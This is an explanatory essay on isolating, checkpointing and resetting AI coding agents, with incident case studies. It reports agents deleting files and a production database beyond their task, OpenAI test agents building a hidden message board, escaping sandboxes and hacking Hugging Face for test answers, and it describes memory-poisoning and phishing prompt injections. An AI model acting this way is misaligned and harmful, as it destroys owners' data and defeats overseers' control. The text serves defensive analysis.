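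Docker chose microVMs because coding agents often need to build and run containers, and running Docker inside an ordinary container requires elevated privileges that weaken the isolation. In Docker Sandboxes, each microVM has its own copy of the Docker software, so the agent can use it without affecting the developer's other containers.

A stronger kernel boundary doesn't stop every attack. gVisor's documentation lists some it can't prevent, including attacks that read secrets through the timing of a shared processor, which are related to Lampson's covert channels. gVisor also can't help if a flaw in the software that starts containers lets one start without it. Anthropic's experience suggests that the newer software around the boundary deserves the most suspicion. Its hypervisors and gVisor have been dependable, but a proxy the company wrote itself failed in the Cowork leak.

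### Moving the valuable parts out

Anthropic learned what makes an environment disposable from an early version of Managed Agents, its service for running other companies' agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how that version put everything for one agent into a single container: the sandbox where code ran, the log of events, and the control loop, which is the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. The container wasn't disposable, because the whole session was lost if it failed. When a container stopped responding, engineers had to get it working again, and Anthropic concluded that it had adopted a pet, in Bias's sense.

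Finding the fault was also hard because the engineers could see only a stream of events from outside, in which a bug in the control loop looked the same as a lost network message or a dead container. They could have opened a shell inside the container, but the container often held a customer's data.

Anthropic then separated the three parts. The log is now in durable storage. The control loop runs outside the container and uses the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a name and an input and getting text back. If the container fails while the agent is running the developer's test, the control loop reports a failed tool call to Claude, much as it would for a mistyped command. If Claude retries, the service can build a new container from the recipe, and the session continues.

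The control loop is replaceable too, because it writes each event to the log as it goes. If it crashes, a new one uses the session ID to fetch the log and resumes from the last event. The separation also let Anthropic keep credentials in a vault outside the sandbox.

A new container doesn't have the files the agent wrote in the old one. The log lists every tool call and its result, so Claude can see what it did and repeat much of it, but repeating a command doesn't always produce the same file. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the service saves a checkpoint of the container when a session goes idle. A crash during a long run could still lose whatever the agent had written since the last checkpoint.

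An environment becomes disposable when its owner has moved everything worth keeping out of it. The containers in the second design were disposable because the session's history was no longer inside them, though they were no sturdier than those in the first. The history still has to be stored somewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* calls the service "stateful by design" because it stores conversations, sandbox state and outputs on Anthropic's servers.

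Cowork went through a similar change. Anthropic first ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, so any startup failure made the product unusable. It then moved the control loop, the program that directs the agent, outside the machine so that Claude could still respond and help the user find the fault. The code that Claude runs stays inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the machine's limits on files and network access still apply to that code.

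### How checkpoints work

Deleting an environment also deletes any useful set-up inside it, such as packages that took an hour to install. If the owner saves a checkpoint after the set-up, they can return to it instead of starting again from the original image.

Fly.io's disposable computers, called Sprites, can save and restore checkpoints quickly because of how they store files. *The Design & Implementation of Sprites* explains that the system divides data into blocks that never change and puts them in object storage, a cloud service that keeps data independently of any one server. A separate index records where the blocks are, and the disk attached to the server is only a cache.

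Suppose a file consists of blocks A, B and C when the owner takes a checkpoint. The agent then changes the middle of the file. The system keeps block B, writes a new block D, and updates the file's index to point to A, D and C. To restore the checkpoint, the system puts back the old index, which points to A, B and C, so it doesn't have to copy the file back. The checkpoint takes up little extra space because both versions share A and C.

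The agent runs in a container inside the Sprite's virtual machine, and a restore restarts this container rather than the whole machine. The software that saves and restores checkpoints runs in the same virtual machine, outside the container. This is convenient, but an intruder that broke out of the container would be running alongside the software meant to remove it, though the virtual machine would still separate it from the host.

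Agents can also take and restore checkpoints themselves. Fly.io's documentation page *Checkpoints* recommends that an agent save one before a risky step, such as reinstalling all of a project's packages, and restore it if the step fails. This works well for recovering from mistakes, but it is a poor defense against a compromised agent, which might never restore a clean checkpoint or might save a new one after the compromise.

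The same page warns that checkpoints don't replace Git, since a restore also discards any good work done after the checkpoint. Restores can also fail. In a thread on Fly.io's forum, *Unrecoverable sprites after checkpoint restore*, a customer reported never managing to recover machines that wouldn't start after a restore. One report can't show how common the problem is, but anyone whose only copy of their work was on such a machine would have lost it.

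### Deleting, restoring and resuming

Deleting an environment, restoring a checkpoint and resuming after a pause remove different things, though each can look like a fresh start. A Sprite pauses after about 30 seconds without activity. According to *Lifecycle and Persistence*, another page of Fly.io's documentation, it first goes "warm", with its memory frozen, and later "cold", when the system shuts the machine down and discards the memory. The user can't see which state it is in.

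| Operation | Files | Running programs |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming a warm Sprite | All kept | Continue where they stopped |
| Resuming a cold Sprite | All kept | Stopped, but registered services start again |
| Restoring a checkpoint | Replaced with the saved version | Stopped, but services in the saved version start again |
| Deleting and rebuilding | Back to the original image | Only those the image starts |

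A service here is a program that the owner has registered to start automatically. Resuming doesn't remove harmful files. A cold start removes malicious code that exists only in memory, but the owner can't count on a cold start because the Sprite may only have been warm.

### What a true reset requires

Rebuilding returns an environment to a known good state only if the recipe is complete. If an engineer fixed something by hand inside the old machine, the new one will lack that fix, and people will be reluctant to delete a machine they can't reproduce.

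The recipe should also produce the same machine each time. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes how customers of Managed Agents can specify exact package versions. If the developer's recipe specifies the newest version of her library instead, a rebuild may download the tampered release she was trying to remove. Anthropic doesn't keep old versions of these environment settings and advises customers who change them often to keep their own record. Without one, they can't tell what an earlier session ran on. Exact versions also preserve known flaws. If an intruder got in through one of them, the rebuilt machine has the same flaw until someone changes the recipe.

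Everything writable has to be deleted along with the machine. Stapelberg defines his virtual machines in text files and prefers a model in which nothing persists unless he explicitly shares it with his computer. But besides the shared folders, his configuration gives each machine an eight-gigabyte disk for /var, the directory where Linux programs keep logs, databases and other changing data. The disk is a file on his computer, so he has to delete that file too for a clean start.

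A writable cache shared by several environments is worse, because a compromised agent can leave something in it for the next environment to pick up. Stapelberg's machines share his computer's store of installed software but can only read it, and anything they add goes into a temporary layer in memory. Docker Sandboxes don't even share image layers, so each one downloads and stores its own, which a post on Docker's blog calls "Wasteful. Worth it." However, supported agents can by default all write to one shared store of skills, which are files of instructions that agents load when they need them.

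Machines cloned from a memory snapshot need an extra step. Some cloud services start a machine, let its programs finish loading, save its memory and disk, and then start every later machine from that snapshot. The clones begin with identical memory, including any secrets and the state of their random-number generators. Most software generators calculate a long sequence deterministically from a random seed, so two clones with the same state will produce the same numbers.

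*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper about Amazon's cloud service Lambda, describes the consequences. Two clones may give different records the same identifier, or send two requests under the same token, which the receiving system then treats as one request. The most serious consequences are in cryptography. Some common methods of encryption combine each message P with a stream of bits K, calculated from a secret key and a number that must never repeat with that key. If two clones use the same key and number, they encrypt their messages as P₁ ⊕ K and P₂ ⊕ K, where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted messages gets

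(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂,

from which K has disappeared. Anyone who knows or can guess one message can then work out the other.

Giving the operating system a new seed solves only part of the problem, because many programs have their own random number generators. The paper proposed letting a program mark memory that the system should wipe before saving the snapshot. When restored, the program would detect the zeros in place of its generator's state and fetch a new seed. The same mechanism could keep secrets out of the snapshot.

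Another mechanism gives a machine a new identification number each time it starts from a snapshot, which prompts the Linux kernel to reseed its random number generator. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, admitted in a 2024 presentation, *#SNAPSAFETY*, that this was "slightly racy", meaning that a program might draw a number before the kernel had reseeded. In *Working with snapshots*, AWS now tells developers to create identifiers and secrets only after a clone has started. It also supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that is safe to clone.

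These duplicates also make deletion less effective. If an attacker steals a secret that was in memory when AWS saved the snapshot, every later clone will still start with that secret, even after the compromised clone is deleted.

Finally, a checkpoint has to be older than the compromise to remove it. Suppose the developer uses a Sprite and saves checkpoint v1 on Monday. On Tuesday the agent installs the tampered library, whose installer registers a hidden service. On Wednesday the test passes, and she saves v2 with the comment "tests green". On Thursday she notices strange network traffic and restores v2. The restore stops the intruder's program, since checkpoints don't include memory. But v2 contains the file that registers the hidden service, so the Sprite starts the intruder's program again.

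Restoring v1 would remove the service, but only until the agent installed the same library again. She also has to work out when the trouble started, a diagnosis that disposability was supposed to make unnecessary. Sprites make this somewhat easier because she can browse the last five checkpoints without restoring them and look for the first one that contains the hidden service. Doing this from a clean machine would be safer, because an intruder might have altered the tools she uses for the comparison.

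A clean checkpoint may no longer exist by the time she needs it. Fly.io also saves checkpoints automatically but deletes older ones over time. If a system saved one every hour and kept the latest 24, and an intruder went unnoticed for two days, all 24 would be compromised. When nobody knows when the compromise began, it is safer to delete the machine and start again from the original image, as long as nobody has tampered with the image or its recipe.

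### What the boundary hides

An isolation boundary also makes it harder to see what an agent is doing. Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic explained that the virtual machine containing Claude also kept the monitoring software out, so the software could detect only a single opaque process. Administrators can retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterward, but Anthropic concedes that these don't replace live monitoring.

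Managed Agents keeps its log outside the sandbox, so the log survives when the container is deleted. But it records only model calls, tool calls and their results. For the tampered library, it would contain the installation command and whatever the installer printed, and a careful attacker would make sure the installer printed nothing unusual. The best evidence of what the script did would be on the sandbox's disk, so an owner who deletes the sandbox as soon as something looks wrong would destroy that evidence.

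Some monitoring can take place at the boundary. Docker Sandboxes send outbound connections through a proxy on the developer's computer, where she can control which destinations the agent contacts. gVisor can observe more because it handles every system call from the sandbox, and its documentation describes a monitoring feature that can help detect an intruder inside. With this feature on, a security team could see the installer open the file that held the developer's keys, if someone had set up monitoring for it.

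## How much damage can an agent do under each approach?

Anthropic divides the risk of running an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, much as Yu does. Applying this to each thing the agent can reach gives a simple way to compare disposability with restriction. Call these things assets: a folder of files, say, or a database. The expected loss per run is the average over many runs, including all those in which nothing goes wrong:

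expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ,

where p₁ is the probability that the agent harms the first asset during a run, c₁ is the cost of that harm, and so on for every asset within reach. Disposability lowers the costs, because the owner of a wrecked environment pays only to rebuild it. Restriction lowers the probabilities, or removes an asset from the sum if the agent can no longer reach it.

### A worked example

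Suppose, using invented figures, that on each run an agent has a 1% chance of wrecking a workspace worth $5,000 and a 0.01% chance of destroying a database worth $1 million. The workspace adds 0.01 × $5,000 = $50 to the expected loss per run, and the database adds 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100. A developer could make the workspace disposable, so that rebuilding it costs $2, or cut off the agent's access to the database, or do both.

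| Set-up | Workspace | Database | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | $50 | $100 | $150 |
| Disposable workspace | $0.02 | $100 | $100.02 |
| No database access | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Both | $0.02 | $0 | $0.02 |

Restriction beats disposability here only because the database is so valuable. If it were worth less than about $500,000, the disposable workspace would be the better single measure. The two-cent figure applies only if she waits for an accident before rebuilding. If she rebuilds for every run, she pays $2 each time, which is still far less than $50.

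Rebuilding makes up for a loss only under certain conditions. *Can You Undo It?* gives three for restoring something exactly: someone has saved the full earlier state, the person in charge can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A leak always breaks the third condition, so its expected cost must be added separately. Suppose each run has a 0.05% chance of leaking source code, at a cost of $200,000. That adds $100 to every row of the table, raising the expected cost of the set-up with both measures from $0.02 to $100.02 per run. Resetting the machine doesn't reduce the added $100, but an egress rule that stopped nine leaks in ten would bring the total down to $10.02.

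Disposability can make things worse. People who run agents in throwaway machines often turn off permission prompts, as Stapelberg does, and this may make accidents more likely. If it tripled both of the original probabilities, damage to the disposable workspace would still cost only six cents per run on average. But if the agent could still reach the database, damage there would average $300 per run, twice the original total.

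The probabilities are hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that the chance of destroying the database is no higher than 0.01% per run, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without an accident, and a new model would probably come out before she finished. Collections of incidents don't help much. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, but it gives neither the cost of the damage nor the number of runs that went well. The developer can much more easily find out what an agent can reach and how much that would cost to replace. This is a reason to prefer measures that work whatever the probability, such as removing access altogether or keeping a clean copy.

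An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. At 10,000 runs a year, a 0.01% chance per run of losing the database means a 63% chance of losing it at least once in the year. The expected loss is only $100 per run, but a single incident would cost $1 million, which could bankrupt a small company.

### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has disappeared, but TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covered it, and a Russian report by Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains the mechanism in more detail. Nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss.

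The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project on the same Windows computer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes this as rebuilding a testing environment for software that analyzes stock-options data. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. But the mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to another location on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there. The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the mirror.

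The deletion also damaged the folder where Git keeps the project's history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. The script had already finished when the agent warned him that it had broken something. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, so he had little chance of interrupting it in time.

If the agent had run the same script on a full copy of the project inside a virtual machine, with no connection to the original, the developer would have lost only the work he hadn't yet exported. He could have deleted the machine and made another copy. The mirror looked like a disposable copy, but something in it led back to the original. The agent's job was to delete the mirror, which would have been safe without that connection.

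A recent backup on another computer would have helped nearly as much. Restricting the agent's permissions would have been harder to get right. A rule that lets an agent write only inside the project folder also lets it delete everything in that folder, so the developer would have needed a rule that allowed changes only to the mirror and checked where each junction led. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

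Users may also turn off a restriction that obstructs ordinary work, and it lowers the expected loss only while it is on. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes giving Codex full access because it could create files in its sandbox only by running Python scripts. A day later, 240 gigabytes of his files were gone, and four recovery programs could not restore them in usable form. This is one user's account, and he may be wrong about the cause.

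### Mounted folders

An agent in a disposable environment can still destroy a user's files. In Claude Cowork, the software can create a new virtual machine if Claude ruins the current one. But Cowork mounts the user's own folder in that machine, so if the folder is writable and Claude deletes a photograph in it, the original is gone.

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how the investor Nick Davidov used Cowork soon after its launch in January 2026 to tidy his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to remove only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files, using commands that bypassed the computer's Trash. Davidov got them back only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Docker sells a competing way to run agents and has an interest in such stories, but Anthropic describes the same mechanism.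 It says that a compromised Claude could damage anything in the selected folder, which is meant to be the only thing Claude can reach until the user connects other services.

Restricting an agent to one folder is worthwhile because it protects the rest of the computer. But people choose a folder because they want work done on it, so it often contains something they would hate to lose. If the agent destroys the folder, the user loses its full value, whereas losing a disposable virtual machine does almost no harm.

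Owners who mount more than one folder can lose more. The CyberSec Guru, a security website, describes a command that was meant to delete the entire file system of a Linux environment running inside Windows. Windows makes its own drives available under a folder in that file system, so the command also deleted files from several unrelated projects on the C: and D: drives.

Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The last option would have blocked the deletion of the photographs, though a program that can write to a file can usually ruin it by overwriting it. It is safer to mount the originals read-only and have the agent put its results in a separate folder. This works well for summarizing documents or converting images, but less well for tidying a cluttered desktop, where the user wants the originals moved or deleted. The agent could instead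 tidy a copy, which the user would inspect before replacing the original, but this takes extra disk space and some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported on April 25, 2026, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on, the previous afternoon. The AI Incident Database's page *Jer Crane* also dates the deletion to Friday, April 24.

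The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before making them live, it came across a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It used a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Within nine seconds, a single request to Railway's API had deleted the production data and the backups stored with it.

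A disposable machine would not have prevented this. If the agent had been working in a new microVM with the same files, it would still have had access to the token, and Railway would have accepted the same request. Deleting the microVM afterward would have discarded any changes to its files but not restored the database. PocketOS had an environment where mistakes were supposed to do little harm, but the token worked outside it.

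The company's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands that nobody had requested, but no software enforced them, so they made no difference either. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the facts. The deletion would have failed if the token had lacked the power to delete volumes, if an egress rule had blocked Railway's API, or if deletion had required a confirmation step that the agent couldn't complete by itself.

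Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively gave unlimited access. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said that tokens with narrower access existed, but conceded that Railway's set-up process made it easy to end up with more access than the work required.

They also differed about the backups. Crane cited Railway's own documentation, under which wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and pointed out that a copy in the same blast radius as the original is hardly a backup. Adding up the expected loss for each asset separately gives the wrong answer for backups, because losing either the original or the backup does little harm while the other survives. If an agent had an independent 0.01% chance of destroying each of them, it would destroy both in one run out of 100 million. If both are on one volume, a single request destroys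 both, and the chance rises to one in 10,000.

Abdelwahab said Railway keeps separate offsite backups in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway also changed its API to give users 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion, as its website already did.

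Because the database survived, the damage was much smaller than it could have been, but it was still considerable. Crane also couldn't have counted on getting the data back. Earlier in April, a customer who had lost a volume in the same way asked Railway for help in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. More than 30 hours after his own loss, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything, and the newest backup he could restore himself was three months old. That Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no records of the bookings. Crane helped his customers piece the bookings together from payments, calendars and emails.

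### Does a microVM solve the wrong problem?

Luke Hinds, a programmer writing as decodebytes in *Why your microVM sandbox solves a particular problem very well*, argues that people who put an agent in a microVM often protect themselves against the wrong thing. A microVM stops code from breaking out and attacking the host. But a coding agent can do most of its harm without breaking out, because its owner has put the project in the microVM with it, often along with the keys it needs to upload changes or use a cloud service. If the agent reads a file of passwords and sends it to a stranger's website, the hypervisor won't stop it, because hypervisors separate machines and don't check what programs do inside them.

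Hinds wants a second set of rules that covers individual files and internet addresses, so that an agent can read the source code but not the folder of secrets beside it. He also wants to keep real credentials from the agent. He promotes his own tool, nono, which enforces such rules. He offers no data for his estimate that confusing the two kinds of protection leaves out 80% of current concerns about agents.

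Most coding work needs little access to anything outside the virtual machine. To fix a failed test, the agent needs the source code and a library. It doesn't need the developer's cloud keys. It also doesn't need permission to upload its changes, because the developer can review and upload them herself. A hypervisor can't easily hide one folder from a program, but she can leave that folder out of the machine. She can also filter the machine's network traffic at the boundary, as Docker Sandboxes do.

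Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, which is some evidence for this reply because it suggests that most of the actions that had needed approval could run without outside access. But that figure counts prompts rather than tasks. A task might need a hundred local commands and one database connection, and that connection could carry most of the risk.

Hinds thinks that honest mistakes cause far more of the damage than attacks do. If he is right, that partly undermines his case, because a microVM with its own copy of the files would have reduced a mistake like the script that followed the junctions to a short delay. His objection applies much better to mistakes that involve the owner's credentials, such as the one at PocketOS. The agent there was working on a system whose parts ran at a cloud provider, and it may have needed some access to that provider. Agents that deploy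 software or answer customers need outside access to do anything useful.

The objection is therefore weak when a developer copies only one project into a microVM, unless the source code is confidential, and strong when she copies in her whole home folder. Hinds accepts that the two kinds of protection work together and recommends using both.

### How many actions are irreversible?

The reply to Hinds would be stronger if agents rarely did anything that a reset couldn't undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the largest published sample, 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

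Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. Claude couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests. The sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of it is software engineering. Coding agents make many small edits in a row, which lowers the share of irreversible actions.

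A small share of calls can affect a large share of runs. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and these were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992^100) of including at least one. The actual distribution is almost certainly uneven, since an agent that answers customers' emails may do something irreversible in every run, while one that repairs tests may never do so. Anthropic analyzed calls in isolation, so it couldn't measure the share of runs that included an irreversible call.

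*Can You Undo It?* gives a much higher figure because it counts available tools rather than calls. It covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. It labels 62.1% of the tools read-only and 21.5% irreversible, so more than half of the tools that change something are irreversible. The labels are drafts produced with the help of AI, and they may overstate how reversible the tools are. When one of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 of them, again with AI assistance, he agreed with 75, rated 67 as harder to reverse and rated six as easier.

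The two results are compatible, since an agent can have a tool for sending payments and spend nearly all its time reading files. The kind of work also matters. The same paper replayed 1,209 recorded, attack-free runs of benchmark tasks and counted how often a cautious rule would have made the agent stop and ask. The rule applied to any action that might not be exactly reversible or might send out data the agent had already read. It would have stopped 1,904 of 8,761 calls, about 22%. The rule covers a broader category of actions than Anthropic's, and the tasks were things like banking and booking travel rather than coding.

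None of these figures measures harm. Most irreversible actions are what the user wanted, such as sending an email to the right person. An action that changes nothing can also lead to a serious loss. For example, reading a file of keys is reversible until the agent sends the keys somewhere.

If an agent has only a few narrow tools, its owner can probably tell from the list of tools whether a disposable machine is enough. But a coding agent usually has a shell, and what a shell can do depends on what the agent finds while it is working. At PocketOS, the agent could delete the production database because of a token in an unrelated file, and Crane didn't know that the token had that power. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper about changing an agent's instructions partway through a task, treats the share of reversible actions as a fixed property of the task, determined by the available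 tools before the run begins, which doesn't hold for an agent with a shell.

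## What remains after the environment is destroyed?

When the developer deletes her virtual machine, its files disappear and its programs stop, but any payments the agent made from it and any notes the agent saved elsewhere remain. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes what an agent knows from the changes it has made to the world. The owner can always roll back the agent's knowledge by deleting the later part of its working text, but can reverse only some of the changes to the world.

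This separation fails when an agent writes what it knows to a shared service or somebody's inbox, because cutting the agent's working text doesn't remove those copies. Rolling back only the agent's knowledge can also cause harm, since an agent that has forgotten a payment may make it again.

### Six things that survive

In the test repair, a deletion could leave six kinds of effect behind:

| What survives | Example | Can the developer reverse it? |
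|---|---|---|
| Changes to outside systems | The agent publishes a faulty release | Sometimes, if the other system allows it |
| Disclosed data | The tampered installer sends her keys to a stranger | No, though she can replace the keys |
| Sent messages | The agent tells a customer that the fault is fixed | No, she can only send a correction |
| Shared caches and services | The agent puts the tampered library in a cache that other environments use | Yes, by clearing the cache |
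| The agent's stored memory | The agent notes that the tampered library is the right one to install | Yes, if she finds the note |
| Exported work | The repaired files include a harmful line of code | Yes, until somebody runs it |

The damage from a leak or a payment occurs outside the environment and usually stays there. Caches, memories and exported files can reintroduce a problem when the developer or her software loads them into the next environment, even if she has rebuilt the machine from a clean image.

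*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, explains that payments and messages often can't be undone because the agent doesn't own the systems that hold them. Only 27 of the 435 works it classified offered any way to roll anything back. It recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. A developer who later discovers that a record was false can then list the actions that depended on it without reviewing everything the agent did.

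### Poisoned memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions so they don't have to relearn a project each time. Suppose on Monday the agent reads the library's documentation, in which an attacker has hidden the sentence "this project sends its test logs to the following address". The agent saves this as a fact about the project. On Tuesday the developer notices something odd, deletes the machine and builds a new one from the original image. On Wednesday the new machine loads the agent's memory, and the agent sends the logs to the attacker. Comparing the new machine with its image would reveal nothing wrong, because the harmful sentence came from the agent's memory, which is stored separately from both.

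Anthropic calls this persistent memory poisoning and expects it to become a bigger threat as agents keep more information between sessions. It lists a product's memory feature, files of standing instructions, mounted folders and the saved state of scheduled agents as places where content can be planted. Anything planted there reaches the agent every time it starts. Intruders have long done the same with ordinary malware by setting it to restart with the computer.

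Anthropic suggests having a classifier check what an agent loads at the start of a session. That should catch crude instructions, but it could miss a false statement about where logs go, which looks much like a true one. The developer could instead delete the memory along with the machine, but she would lose everything useful in it. Or she could keep the memory under version control and restore an earlier version. She would then have to work out when the false note appeared, as she would when choosing a clean checkpoint. If each note were stored with its source, she could instead remove everything the agent had learned from the library's documentation.

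Messages can carry instructions too. After the internal exercise in which a phishing email got Claude to send out cloud keys, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

### Exported work

An owner can run an agent with no memory and no shared cache, but she can't avoid exporting its work, because that work is the reason for running it. Exported code also tends to run with more access than the agent had. The agent in the virtual machine had no cloud keys, but the developer runs its code on her laptop, which has them, and later on the company's servers.

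The agent might also make a harmful change outside the program itself, by adding the tampered library to the project's list of required packages, so that every new environment installs it, or by changing the project's settings. The flaw that let Claude Code run a command from a downloaded project's settings before the user had consented would have worked just as well on a project that came out of a sandbox. Anthropic fixed it by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the folder as trustworthy, but a developer will usually trust a folder that her own agent has just worked on.

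She can reduce the risk by exporting only the changes to files the task concerned, in a list short enough to read. She can then apply them to a clean copy of the project and run the test in a second new environment that holds no secrets. This would also reveal a repair that works only because of something the agent installed by hand on the first machine, but not code that behaves well during the test and badly afterward. If she finds such code later, Git can restore the earlier version of the project, but it can't undo what the code has already done elsewhere.

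### OpenAI's message board

The July 2026 breakout from OpenAI's test environment involved most of these leftovers, and the most important was a shared service. OpenAI trained and tested its models in containers, one per run. Many of the runs were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but some needed to install software, so their containers could reach Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally.

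According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run on May 12 left a note in Artifactory, a package service, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found notes there and added their own, and they came to use the service to exchange messages. The notes remained after the containers of the agents that wrote them were deleted. Each container met Lampson's requirement that a confined program be memoryless, but the system as a whole did not, because the package service kept the notes.

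By July 4 the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials, blocked a route it knew the agents had used, and rebuilt the service. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. Another team had seen an agent using the board in late May, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't know it existed or why it mattered.

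The rebuilt service was running by July 8, and agents created a new message board in it that same day. The rebuild had removed the old notes but kept a place where many agents could read and write. The agents that started the new board used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI also found that serious forms of unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. A habit learned in training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and the security team's rebuild didn't change them.

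Over the following days, agents got past the isolation controls, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their tests. Redwood Research investigated the incident with METR. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between July 7 and 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents could build on what others had discovered, so they no longer had to start from nothing when a run was restarted.

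Tests that reward breaking into computers may not fully explain this. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, mentions that agents also cheated on tasks involving a spreadsheet and a protein database. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organization Palisade Research studies the behavior of AI agents, told Reuters that this was more worrying than cheating on security tests alone. The cheating on other tasks also means that an owner can't assume a shared service is safe just because the agents using it have harmless tasks.

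On July 19, a run of a different internal model found material that earlier runs had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator access. The new model had taken no part in collecting this material, which included a key. The earlier runs had obtained the key on July 13, after the July rebuild, and OpenAI hadn't reset the storage since then.

An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests. It reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI also added restrictions by requiring every workload in this research environment to run in a microVM, initially denying all outbound network access, and blocking access to Artifactory, which it later removed from the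 environment. By July 23 it had shut down all work with the family of models involved and locked away their weights.

The first response had also combined a reset with restrictions, but those restrictions covered only the routes the team had already discovered, and the agents found others. Removing the service closed every route through it, including undiscovered ones. A read-only package service would have been less disruptive but would have worked only as long as the agents found no flaw in it.

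Rebuilding the environment at OpenAI could not retrieve the data that agents had copied from Hugging Face or make the stolen credentials secret again. Hugging Face had to replace those credentials itself, and had already replaced two by the time OpenAI contacted it.

### Paying twice

Restoring a checkpoint can turn one outside effect into two. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that a user asks to send $500 to Bob:

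| Event | Agent's record | Bank's record |
|---|---|---|
| The software saves a checkpoint | Payment not yet made | Nothing paid |
| The agent pays Bob | Payment made | $500 paid |
| The agent crashes, and the software restores the checkpoint | Payment not yet made | $500 paid |
| The agent pays Bob again | Payment made | $1,000 paid |

The agent does nothing unreasonable at any point. Its record tells it that Bob is still waiting for the money.

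Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the trials don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But they also found user reports of related faults, including resent emails and repeated charges, in 12 agent frameworks. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes the same failure in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, where one approval led to two payments.

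The standard defense in payment systems is to give each payment a unique number, called an idempotency key. The bank stores the number with the result of the payment. If another request arrives with the same number, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. Bob therefore receives $500 in total if the agent sends number 7041 both before and after the crash, but he receives another $500 if the agent uses a different number after the crash.

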